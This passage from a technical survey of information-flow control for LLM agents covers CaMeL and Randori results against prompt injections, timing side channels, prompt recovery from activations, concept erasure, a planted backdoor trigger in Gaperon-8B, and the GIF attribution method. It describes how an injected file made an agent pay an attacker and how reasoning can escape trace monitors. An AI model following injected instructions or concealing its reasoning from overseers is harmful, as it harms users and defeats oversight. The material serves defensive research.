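Most of these runs provide little evidence about label tracking. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the plan for the user's task contains no tool call that would serve the attack. For example, a plan that summarises recent transactions never calls the tool for sending money. Writing the plan before reading untrusted data is enough to stop such attacks. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successes.

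With CaMeL's policy checks on, no attack succeeded in the completed runs, but CaMeL finished only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%) with each of the two models tested. Randori and CaMeL with the checks off each finished roughly twice as many. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, but that isn't true of the banking tasks with full checks.

Without checks, CaMeL still resisted 138 of the 141 harder attack runs with MiMo-v2.5. Two of the supposedly easy attacks also succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any instruction in the file, so the attacker could choose the action even though the plan was fixed in advance.

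The comparison doesn't show that a proof makes agents more useful, because Garby and colleagues deliberately gave Randori's tools looser policies than CaMeL's and let Randori's plans endorse values. When they removed `endorse`, Randori completed noticeably fewer tasks. LLMbda's theorem would also hold under stricter policies that blocked more tasks.

Both successful attacks used the same task and injection. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaced the file with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the details from the file, and the agent paid the attacker. The label on the account number recorded only that it came from the file, which doesn't establish that the bill is genuine. The attacks are consistent with the theorem, which gives no integrity guarantee for data that a program endorses.

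Removing `endorse` blocks the attack, but it also prevents the agent from paying a genuine bill that it reads from a file. An operation that released secrets would have a similar weakness, because the labels would show that the program released the diagnosis deliberately, but not whether the patient wanted it released.

### Hidden reasoning inside a call

LLMbda treats the model as an oracle that takes a conversation and returns a random reply. The proof assumes nothing about tokens, layers or activations, so it holds even though different prompts almost surely produce different activations. In the fork program, the request for `note` contains the same text whether the diagnosis is diabetes or asthma, so the model's activations, hidden trace and answer have the same distributions in both cases.

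A designer can include a reasoning trace in the theorem by treating it as part of the reply. The oracle then returns the pair (z, a), where z is the trace and a is the answer, and both parts get the conversation's label. In a public conversation, this protects the diagnosis even from someone who reads the trace. In a secret conversation, the whole trace and the answer are secret. Under the theorem, no part of a reply can get a less strict label, even if that part doesn't depend on the diagnosis. A programmer who wants a public answer has to ask for it in a separate call that doesn't contain the secret.

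The service that runs the model also has to behave like the oracle, so its reply may depend only on the conversation that the program supplies. Some services keep earlier reasoning for later turns, and Otroshi Shahreza found that models sometimes repeat private data from that reasoning. If the service carried the trace from the `fit` question into the request for `note`, the email could depend on the diagnosis even though it is labeled public. To prevent this, the service would have to discard the trace when the fork ends. If the service also logs traces, LLMbda cannot control who reads them.

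### Timing and token counts

LLMbda's theorem compares the values and conversations that a program produces, but not how long the program takes. In the fork program, the email to the employer can't go out until the model has answered the question about fitness. Suppose the model generates 100 tokens per second, and writes 900 hidden tokens about diabetes but only 500 about asthma. The email then arrives four seconds later for diabetes than for asthma, even though every label is correct and the theorem holds.

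Response times do reveal this kind of information. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, estimated the number of output tokens from the response time, even over a network connection to a commercial model. They used token counts to identify the target language of a translation with more than 75% precision, and the class a model assigned to a text with more than 70% precision. Their attacks relied on output length in general, and a hidden trace also adds to the response time.

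An observer may not need timing measurements to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that most major providers withhold the trace but charge for its tokens. In its example, the provider reports 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 are hidden reasoning.

This count can't always be worked out from the text the provider shows. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported count averaged 1,687 thinking tokens, while the visible reasoning came to only about 359. A program that reads the count should give it the conversation's label. A bill sent straight to an administrator bypasses the program and its labels.

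Network traffic can reveal more than the total time. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets as the answer arrives. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers a related leak from speculative decoding, a technique in which the system drafts several tokens at once and keeps those the model accepts. The number of accepted tokens depends on the text and affects packet sizes, and attackers used this to identify queries with over 90% accuracy.

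Information can also leak through caches that several users share. Providers often store the computation for the beginning of a prompt to reuse it. An attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and measure the delay before the first token, which is shorter when the guess is correct. Clearing a conversation in LLMbda doesn't clear the provider's cache.

*Mirage* (2026) limits this leak by making response times nearly equal for correct and incorrect guesses once an attacker has made enough suspicious attempts. Its bound counts the full leakage from each earlier attempt and a small leakage from each later one. The bound also assumes that, once the delay before the first token is known, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about whether the guess was correct.

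A noninterference statement can cover timing if the formal model records it. *Violet* (2026), a logic for proving security properties of programs, adds a "tick" to a log whenever the program performs an expensive operation. It treats the number of ticks as a public output, so a program runs in constant time if the secret doesn't influence that number. For an agent, every generated token, including hidden ones, could count as a tick.

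Violet compares only the sets of possible outcomes, which is too weak for sampled text. A useful version would require the distribution of tick counts to be the same for both diagnoses. An agent that reasons about the diagnosis would normally fail this test unless it always generated the same number of tokens. Sending every email at a fixed time would hide only the delay, and the system would have to wait long enough for the longest trace it allows.

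## What happens to a secret inside the activations

Fides and LLMbda track labels outside the model and give everything the model writes the label of everything it has read. A finer method would trace the diagnosis through the network and release any result the diagnosis didn't affect. Taint tracking does this for each variable in a program, but inside a transformer it soon marks nearly everything as secret.

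### Why every number ends up secret

Take a vector x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) in which only x₁ depends on the diagnosis. A layer multiplies it by a dense matrix, meaning one whose entries are all non-zero. The first coordinate of the result is

y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃,

and the other two have the same form. Every sum includes x₁, so the rule for explicit flows marks all three coordinates secret after a single multiplication. A real model doesn't even need that step, because the embedding of a secret word is secret in every coordinate from the start. Attention then spreads the label to later positions.

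Suppose a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation reads 1,000 tokens, with the diagnosis at token 100. From that token onward, the layers output about 118 million numbers. Taint tracking marks all of them secret and none of the numbers at earlier positions. These labels are sound, but anyone could work them out from the position of the word "diabetes" without looking at the network.

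In a program, a variable can also lose its label:

```
x = diagnosis        # x is secret
x = 0                # x is public again
send(employer, x)
```

The second line replaces the old value with a public constant. A transformer has no such step, because each attention block and each small network adds its result to the activation that is already there:

new activation = old activation + f(old activation).

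f could remove the diagnosis only by outputting the exact negative of what the old activation contains about it. Even then, the tracker would mark the sum as secret, just as it does when a secret number is multiplied by zero.

Taint labels therefore can't distinguish a full copy of the diagnosis from a negligible effect. GIF uses derivatives to measure the size of the effect. Other researchers have tested directly what an attacker can recover from activations.

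### Recovering the input

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues says that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last position. They also built a recovery method, SipIt, for an attacker who has the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer, for example from a leaked cache. It works from left to right:

1. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token. The attacker runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the stolen activation.
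2. The activation at the second position depends only on the first two tokens. The attacker keeps the first token and tries candidates for the second.
3. The attacker continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

SipIt takes at most about a million trials to recover a 20-token prompt from GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, even though there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. It uses gradients to try promising candidates first. In an average of 28 seconds per prompt, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, including ten random strings of tokens. It also recovered every prompt from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

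The proof that SipIt succeeds relies on the same idealisations as the theorem, including exact real numbers and plain gradient descent. Von Strauss extends the theorem to every layer but notes that the extension doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common. SipIt still picks the right token if the error in the activations is less than half the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce.

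Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, independently ran SipIt on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered all of them. Their own, slower method recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts exactly. It recovered content words almost perfectly and mostly made errors on common function words, so it would be more likely to get "of" wrong than "diabetes". An attacker using this method can also detect a failed recovery without knowing the original text, because the wrong token doesn't reproduce the stolen activation.

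Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is much harder. The theorem implies that this one vector identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a decoder on 500,000 examples from GPT-2. Given one vector, it recovered no prompt exactly and got 7.8% of tokens right. A similar decoder given the vectors for all 32 positions recovered 94% of prompts exactly.

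Bell also tested whether a service could protect stored activations by adding random noise. One kind of noise reduced the 94% to zero, but noise also changes the model's predictions. Bell tried 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise, and none met both of two modest conditions. The model's most likely next token had to stay the same at least half the time, and the best attacker could pick the right prompt from a list of candidates no more than half the time.

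In tests on Mistral 7B, noise designed to defeat an attacker who simply compares distances reduced that attacker's success rate to 7%. But an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed ignored the noisy directions and succeeded every time.

A secret that an attacker can recover from the activations may still be almost invisible in the output. Let δ be the difference between the activations for diabetes and asthma at some position. An attacker who holds the vector needs only a δ larger than the rounding error. The employer sees words, and for a small δ the next-token distribution changes by about

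½ δᵀFδ.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions. The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the prediction is to a change in each direction. Suppose activations had two coordinates, F were diagonal with entries 0.0001 and 1, and δ were (2, 0). The attacker would see two clearly separate points, but the divergence would be only 0.0002. The total variation distance would then be at most 0.01, half the gap in the earlier yes-or-no example.

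The formula covers only the next token. Later positions can also read the altered activation, and a long trace gives a small difference many chances to affect the email.

In a system that tracks labels, stored activations therefore need the same label as the text they came from. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that legal data-protection duties for a prompt should also apply to its activations.

### Deleting the source too late

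At each position, attention computes a key and a value. How closely the key matches a later position's query determines how much of the value that position takes in. The model caches both so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. A designer might therefore hope to erase the diagnosis by deleting the keys and values cached for its tokens.

An experiment with a planted trigger shows how this can fail. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues set the keys and values at the trigger's positions to zero in some layers and measured whether the model still preferred French words.

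Deletion only in late layers had no effect on the switch to French. Extending the deletion back towards layer 17 gradually weakened the switch, and deletion from the first layer onward prevented it every time.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the information from the trigger's tokens into the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the first eight trigger tokens changed almost nothing, but corrupting the ninth, which was in that last position, stopped the switch.

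This experiment tests a trigger with one fixed effect, which the model produces immediately after reading the trigger. An assistant might instead read a private fact, such as a diagnosis, hundreds of tokens before using it and consult it again while writing the email. A late deletion could then remove some of its influence. The experiment also covers only one model, but any transformer can copy information forward in this way, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

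Corrupting the last position stopped the trigger at every layer, but it sometimes made the model produce nonsense, because that position also carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word.

To delete the diagnosis reliably, the system has to remove it from the text, discard the cache from that point on, and run the model again on the remaining tokens. The new activations can then depend on the diagnosis only through remaining tokens that it influenced, such as a trace the model wrote after reading the record. To remove that influence as well, the system has to discard the trace.

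Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, to distinguish French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the signal for French was present and necessary throughout. A designer who uses a linear probe to check for the diagnosis could miss it in the same way.

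### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure edits activations so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them. Each method protects against a certain class of readers, where a reader is any program that tries to infer the attribute from the edited activations.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact guarantee that no linear reader can predict the attribute from the activations better than a constant guess. The guarantee covers any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. A theorem shows that it holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method finds the directions that correlate with the attribute and removes them with the smallest possible change to the activations. For an attribute with two values, it removes a single direction.

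For example, suppose each activation is a single number, which is always 0 for asthma and is −1 or +1 with equal probability for diabetes. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds, but a reader that squares the number identifies the diagnosis every time. If the two diagnoses are equally common, even a hand-picked rule, "diabetes if the number is above 0.5", is right 75% of the time. That accuracy is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses, not the share of correct answers.

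The layers after an edited activation are nonlinear, so the guarantee doesn't prevent them from using the attribute. *LEACE* also describes a way to edit every layer in turn, and tests it by removing information about parts of speech. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions didn't change it. The edits clearly removed something the model relied on, but each one still protects only against linear readers.

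*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear reader without damaging the activations, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the attribute in encrypted form, and the method could not find it without breaking the encryption.

Recent methods still try to hide the attribute from nonlinear readers. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a small neural network to detect the attribute, then shifts each activation to make detection harder. To avoid damaging other information, it allows shifts only in directions in which similar, unedited activations vary. It retrains the detector every eight rounds because removing the easiest clue can expose another.

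The tests covered 13 language models and three attributes: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After the edits, a new two-layer network was trained to recover the attribute. The table shows how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common class. The ranges cover different limits on how much accuracy could be lost on a second task, such as predicting a person's profession.

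| Method | Accuracy above the baseline, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| LEACE | 18.3 to 18.6 |
| Obliviator | 2.7 to 4.3 |
| MANCE++ (MANCE after two simpler edits) | 0.0 to 1.6 |

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) introduced the strongest earlier nonlinear method in this comparison. At the strictest limit, MANCE++ stayed within the allowed damage in 33 of the 39 settings. Avitan and colleagues state that these results were measured with one kind of reader and are not a guarantee. A larger network might recover more.

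In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn the activation into a code that is independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the attribute together. If the code is exactly independent of the attribute, no reader of the code can learn anything about it. If the decoder also rebuilds the activation perfectly, the code has kept everything else in the activation. Training only pushes an estimate of the dependence towards zero on a finite sample, so it may not achieve exact independence or perfect reconstruction.

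The theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, but in the patient's context, insulin on the medication list points to diabetes. No code can keep the insulin entry and also be independent of the diagnosis.

Correlation causes a further problem when a policy permits releasing a fact related to the secret. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-rays that a hospital shares as vectors so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The vectors should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, but collapsed lungs and chest tubes often occur together.

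Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one, and the shared number is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, minus 0.6 if there is a tube. The average is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 with a tube and 0.2 without, so LEACE's guarantee holds. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the number is 0.4 with a tube and 1 without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the number whether the patient has a tube.

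He and colleagues found this pattern in real X-rays. After LEACE, an attacker who ignored the diagnosis detected the tube less accurately than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone, so the data looked safe. But the tube was still detectable among X-rays with the same diagnosis. They also proved that, when the tube and the diagnosis are associated, no edit can make the averages with and without the tube equal both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis.

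Noninterference modulo a released fact compares only runs in which that fact is the same, so the comparison must be made within groups. He and colleagues adapted LEACE to equalise the averages within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, the adapted version restored most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage within each diagnosis. Like the original, it guarantees protection only against linear readers and only on the data used to fit it.

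All these methods also need many labeled examples of the attribute. Avitan and colleagues used 7,200 training examples in each language setting. A hospital could collect that many records of patients with and without diabetes, but no such training set exists for a PIN that appears in one conversation.

### Reasoning in vectors

By late 2026, frontier models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning. The trigger in Gaperon-8B is a small example of how a computation can stay out of the text. For about ten layers, the trigger's signal was in a form that the language probes didn't detect, and then the last layer turned it into French words.

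Some experimental models feed the activation at the last position back in as the next input, instead of sampling a token from it, and repeat this over many steps. A token carries at most about 16 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry at most 65,536 bits, though a model may not use them all. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers prompts made of tokens, so it doesn't establish how much of the original context such a vector would reveal.

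Even when a model writes a full trace, it also passes information through its activations, because later positions attend to the keys and values of earlier ones. When the model writes "now check the dates", the activations at those positions can still contain the diagnosis, and the model can use them when it writes the email.

A label on the trace's tokens doesn't cover this computation. Filtering "diabetes" out of the trace doesn't change the cached activations, and if a model reasons in vectors, the filter has no text to inspect. A system would be unsound if it declared an answer public because the trace never mentioned the diagnosis.

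Labels on whole calls, as in LLMbda, still work, because they don't depend on how the model reaches its answer. If a service keeps the vectors for the next turn or sends them to another model, it has to give them the label of the entire context that produced them.

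## GIF: measuring flow with derivatives

Taint tracking marks as secret everything a transformer computes after reading the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis has a negligible effect. Geometric Information Flow, or GIF, estimates the size of that effect in bits. Adam Štorek and three colleagues at Columbia University introduced it in *GIF* in June 2026, with a theorem they checked in Lean. The theorem covers only very small changes to the numbers that represent the secret. Replacing "diabetes" with "asthma" is a large change that the theorem doesn't cover, so a low score doesn't establish noninterference.

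### From noise to bits

GIF measures the flow from a span, meaning a run of tokens in the context, to one output token. For the word "diabetes" and the next word of the email, the definition works like this:

1. Add random noise U to the embedding of "diabetes". Each coordinate of U is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance τ. Every other token keeps its original embedding.
2. Let the model compute its next-token probabilities from the noisy input and draw a token Y.
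3. The flow is I(U; Y), the mutual information between the noise and the token.

If the noise never changes the probabilities, the flow is zero. Computing it exactly would mean averaging the model's predictions over every possible noise vector, which is impractical with thousands of coordinates. GIF therefore approximates the model near the original embedding, using three matrices:

- J, the Jacobian, contains the derivatives of the final activation with respect to the span's embedding. A small noise vector u moves the activation by about Ju.
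- W is the output matrix, which turns the activation into one score per vocabulary item. The scores move by about WJu.
- diag(p) − ppᵀ turns a change in scores into a change in probabilities. Here p is the list of next-token probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. Adding the same amount to every score gives zero, as it should, because softmax ignores such a shift.

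Together they give

M = JᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)WJ.

For small u, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy and the original prediction is about ½ uᵀMu. This is the earlier formula ½ δᵀFδ, carried back from the activation to the embedding. The score is

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M. Each one measures how sensitive the prediction is to noise in one of a set of perpendicular directions. The formula is the exact mutual information for a simpler system that multiplies U by a fixed matrix and adds standard Gaussian noise. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits.

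Suppose the embedding and the final activation are single numbers, and the model can only answer "yes" or "no". Raising the embedding by 1 raises the activation by 0.5, so J = 0.5. Raising the activation by 1 adds 4 to the score for "yes" and nothing to the score for "no". If the model answers "yes" with probability 0.62, then

M = (4 × 0.5)² × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.94.

With τ = 0.01, a typical nudge is 0.1 and the score is ½ log₂(1.0094), or about 0.007 bits. With τ = 1 it is 0.48 bits. With τ = 100 it is 3.3 bits, more than the one bit a yes-or-no answer can carry. The approximation fails at that point because the simpler system has no upper limit on what it can transmit.

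A bit count therefore means little without the value of τ, and comparisons between spans are more informative. In Štorek and colleagues' main example, a hiring agent reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

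### A cheaper estimate

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each number in the final activation. For Gemma 4 31B, that is 5,376 passes for every output token. GIF avoids this by estimating the trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Since log(1 + a) is never more than a, the score in natural-log units satisfies

½ log det(I + τM) ≤ (τ/2) tr M.

GIF estimates the trace of M by averaging zᵀMz over many random vectors z whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each vector requires one forward and one backward derivative computation through the network, and the software never has to build M. A refinement called Hutch++ reduces the number of vectors needed.

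The trace is less informative than the full score. If τM has one non-zero eigenvalue of 3, the full score is 1 bit. If it has three non-zero eigenvalues of 1, the full score is 1.5 bits. In both cases, the trace is 3 and the upper bound is about 2.2 bits.

Štorek and colleagues compared the estimate with the exact trace for 150 output tokens, using the small model Qwen 3 0.6B. Even the setting that used the least compute ranked the context's tokens in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The estimated sizes were less accurate, with a relative error of 36% even at the setting that used the most compute. GIF is therefore better at finding the most influential tokens than at estimating how many bits they contribute, and the experiments use only the rankings.

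### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the network is smooth near the original embedding. More exactly, there must be constants K and r > 0 such that, for every noise vector u no longer than r, the linear prediction Ju misses the true change in the final activation by at most K‖u‖². Under this assumption,

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The term o(τ) vanishes faster than τ, meaning that its ratio to τ goes to zero. The proof has three steps:

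1. The true flow is the average divergence between each noisy prediction and the mean of all noisy predictions. Nobody can compute that mean, so the proof replaces it with the original prediction p, which can only make the result larger.
2. For small noise, the divergence from p is about ½ UᵀMU, and its average is (τ/2) tr M. Large noise vectors are too rare to matter in the limit.
3. The difference between (τ/2) tr M and the score is at most (τ²/4)(tr M)², which also vanishes faster than τ.

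Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that a particular model satisfies the assumption or that the software computes the score correctly. The theorem also gives no value for the o(τ) term at any particular τ, such as 0.01, so it can't quantify the flow there by itself. Calculating the term would require K and r for the model and context, which GIF doesn't compute.

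The trace estimate adds some uncertainty. A bound derived in Lean assumes the published accuracy of Hutch++ and holds with a chosen probability. Under this bound, estimating the trace to within 10% with 95% probability takes 181 matrix-vector products with M for each span and output token.

### Swapping one diagnosis for another

Noninterference compares the prediction for "diabetes" with the prediction for "asthma". Their embeddings differ by one particular vector δ, which is not small. GIF instead averages over small random changes to the embedding in every direction, almost none of which produce the embedding of a real word.

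A model can have a GIF score of zero and still leak a lot. Take a one-number embedding again, with diabetes at x = 0 and asthma at x = 3, and suppose the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 0.49 − x². At diabetes, the model outputs "yes" with probability 62%. The slope there is zero, so M = 0 and the GIF score is zero for every τ. At asthma, the gap is −8.51, and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.02%. This function satisfies the theorem's assumption, and the theorem still holds, because small changes to x around zero have almost no effect.

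The opposite error is also possible. If the gap is 0.49 + x(3 − x), the slope at diabetes is 3 and the score is positive, even though both diagnoses give the same answer.

Derivatives can bound the effect of a swap, but only if they cover the whole line between the two embeddings. Write M(s) for the matrix M at the point a fraction s of the way from diabetes to asthma. The total variation distance between the two predictions then satisfies

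TV ≤ ½ ∫₀¹ √(δᵀM(s)δ) ds.

In the example with the zero score, the right side is 0.89 and the true distance is 0.62. GIF computes only M(0), which does not guarantee the bound. Evaluating M at a few more points would not guarantee it either, because the prediction could change sharply between them. For a single output token and two known diagnoses, it is easier to run the model on both and compare the probabilities. A derivative is more useful when the alternatives are unknown or too numerous to try.

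Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they use gradients to predict the effect of replacing one of a model's activations with the activation from another prompt. According to *AtP* (2024), the prediction misses many real effects when attention is saturated, because the attention weights then barely respond to small changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error is quadratic in the size of the replacement, so one second-derivative computation can correct for it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between predicted and actual effects (r = 0.09) in the robot-control model π0.5. The gradient predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instruction, but the actual effect was negative.

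Those experiments replaced activations inside the network, not words in the context, so they don't measure GIF's own error. The score can also vanish when the model is nearly certain of its answer, a weakness that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove and test in *Sightline*.

### Frozen tokens in the reasoning trace

Suppose the model reads the diagnosis, writes a hidden trace that ends with "ask for four weeks", and then writes the email. To score the flow from "diabetes" to the word "four" in the email, GIF adds noise to "diabetes" and freezes every other token, including those in the trace. The model can copy "four" from the trace regardless of the noise, so the score may be close to zero, even though the trace might have said "two" if the model had been run with "asthma" instead.

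The score includes some influence that passes through the trace's positions, because the activations there attend to the diagnosis and change with the noise. It leaves out the diagnosis's influence on which tokens the model sampled.

Applying the product rule to the earlier sum over traces z makes the omission precise. Writing ∂ for the derivative with respect to the secret's embedding,

∂P(y | c) = Σ P(y | c, z) ∂P(z | c) + Σ P(z | c) ∂P(y | c, z).

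The first sum is the effect of the diagnosis on the choice of trace. The second is its direct effect on the email once the trace is fixed. A GIF score for a word of the email uses only the derivative in the second sum, and only for the one trace that the model wrote.

The missing part can account for the entire leak. Suppose the trace contains "four" in 90% of runs for diabetes and 10% of runs for asthma, and the email always copies it. Once the trace is fixed, the email doesn't depend on the diagnosis. But an employer who sees only the email, and who considers the two diagnoses equally likely beforehand, still learns an average of 0.53 bits about the diagnosis.

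The theorem covers one output position, and the software scores each output token directly against the tokens before it. *GIF* has no rule for combining scores along a path from the secret through the trace to the answer. The chain rule for mutual information suggests one. With Z for the trace and Y now for the whole email,

I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; Z, Y) = Σ I(U; token t | tokens before t),

where the sum covers every token of the trace and the email. For small noise, a designer could therefore add up the scores of all these tokens, average the total over many sampled runs, and use the result as an upper limit on the flow into the email. The limit would still apply only to small nudges. It would also be high whenever the trace discusses the diagnosis, even if the email doesn't depend on it, which brings back much of the overcounting that GIF was meant to avoid.

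In practice, inputs do influence answers through sampled reasoning, sometimes without being mentioned in it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a small model's answer, the hint was missing from the reasoning at least 80% of the time. Their causal analysis showed that this reasoning could still carry part of the hint's effect to the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that some sentences, typically those that plan or backtrack, have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows, so a small effect of the diagnosis on one such sentence could change the whole email.

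Some attribution methods follow influence from step to step. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a causal model of the parts of a trace and estimate how much each part raises the probability of later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) gives examples in which a graph of such influences finds relevant sentences in the prompt that direct attribution misses. Both methods explain a trace the model has already written, so they don't show what the model would have written for a different diagnosis.

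### RTBAS, the attention-based baseline

The main method that Štorek and colleagues compare with GIF comes from RTBAS, an earlier system for deciding which labels an agent's next step should inherit. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, divide the agent's context into labeled regions and proceed as follows:

1. The agent writes a preliminary message from the full context.
2. A small open model reads the context and the message. For each pair of an input token and an output token, the system multiplies every attention weight by the derivative of the model's prediction error with respect to that weight, and adds up the absolute values.
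3. A small neural network, trained on 40 labeled test cases, uses summaries of these numbers to predict which regions the message depends on. It was right 81% of the time on held-out data.
4. The system joins the labels of those regions and redacts every region that the joined label doesn't cover. The agent then writes its real message from what remains.

A second version uses a language model instead of attention to identify which regions matter. In both versions, redaction limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because the agent can't copy a region it no longer sees into the final message. As with the similar method of Siddiqui and colleagues, the choice of label still depends on the full context and can reveal information.

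On 37 privacy tasks, the attention version asked for unnecessary confirmation in 16.2% of cases, compared with 29.7% for a system that always asks. In 10.8% of cases, the attention version silently withheld private data that the task needed.

### How well GIF finds the relevant tokens

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on agents built from six open-weight models with reasoning turned on: three sizes of Qwen 3, two of GPT-OSS, and Gemma 4 31B. Two of the three benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, contain prompt injections. The third, AgentDAM, tests whether an agent discloses private information while using GitLab, Reddit and shopping sites.

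For each action, they took the k tokens with the highest scores and calculated the share that the benchmark marks as injected or private. A run's score is the highest share among its actions. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows averages over the six models as k rises from 5 to 50. The "simple gradient" method uses only the score of the token that the model produced, not the whole distribution.

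| Benchmark | GIF | Simple gradient | RTBAS attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (integrity) | 0.75 to 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| MSB (integrity) | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (confidentiality) | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.57 |

GIF is much weaker on confidentiality, the property that matters for the patient. Even at k = 50, it ranks a leaking run below a safe one about a quarter of the time. GIF's AUROC on AgentDAM never exceeds 0.61 for Gemma 4 31B.

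This may be partly because AgentDAM records disclosures, while GIF measures influence. An agent that reads a private note and words its reply more cautiously has been influenced by the note without disclosing it. GIF should give that note a high score, which would be a false positive under AgentDAM's labels. A similar mismatch appears in an AgentDojo run where the agent emailed the attacker's address but with the wrong text. AgentDojo counts the attack as a failure, but GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the address to the injected instruction.

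The simple gradient does almost as well as GIF, with average differences of at most 0.03. Most of the detection ability therefore comes from using gradients, and the information-theoretic part of the score, which is required for the theorem, adds little.

GIF's advantage over RTBAS is larger, but it doesn't hold in every test. The comparison uses RTBAS's attention signal only to rank tokens, so it doesn't test the redaction. On AgentDojo with Gemma 4 31B, RTBAS beat GIF at every k from 10 upwards. Xu and colleagues later tested how well both methods identified which inputs reached the output of language model calls in open-source programs. RTBAS was more accurate with all four of their models, though they had trained it on labels for that task and only chosen a threshold for GIF.

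Štorek and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, pick out the influential tokens in a sample of runs. Its AUROC, averaged over the three benchmarks, rose from 0.73 to 0.87 as k increased, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 for GIF. GPT-5.5 cost about nine times as much as GIF, but it did better on Gemma 4 31B's runs for most values of k.

In one AgentDAM example, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment. The comment includes a neighbour's name but not his address, and GIF gives the address a score of zero. *GIF* describes this as certifying zero flow, but the score supports only the claim that tiny changes to the address would hardly have changed the words the model was about to write. A different address could still have led to a different comment.

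### Measuring with a small surrogate

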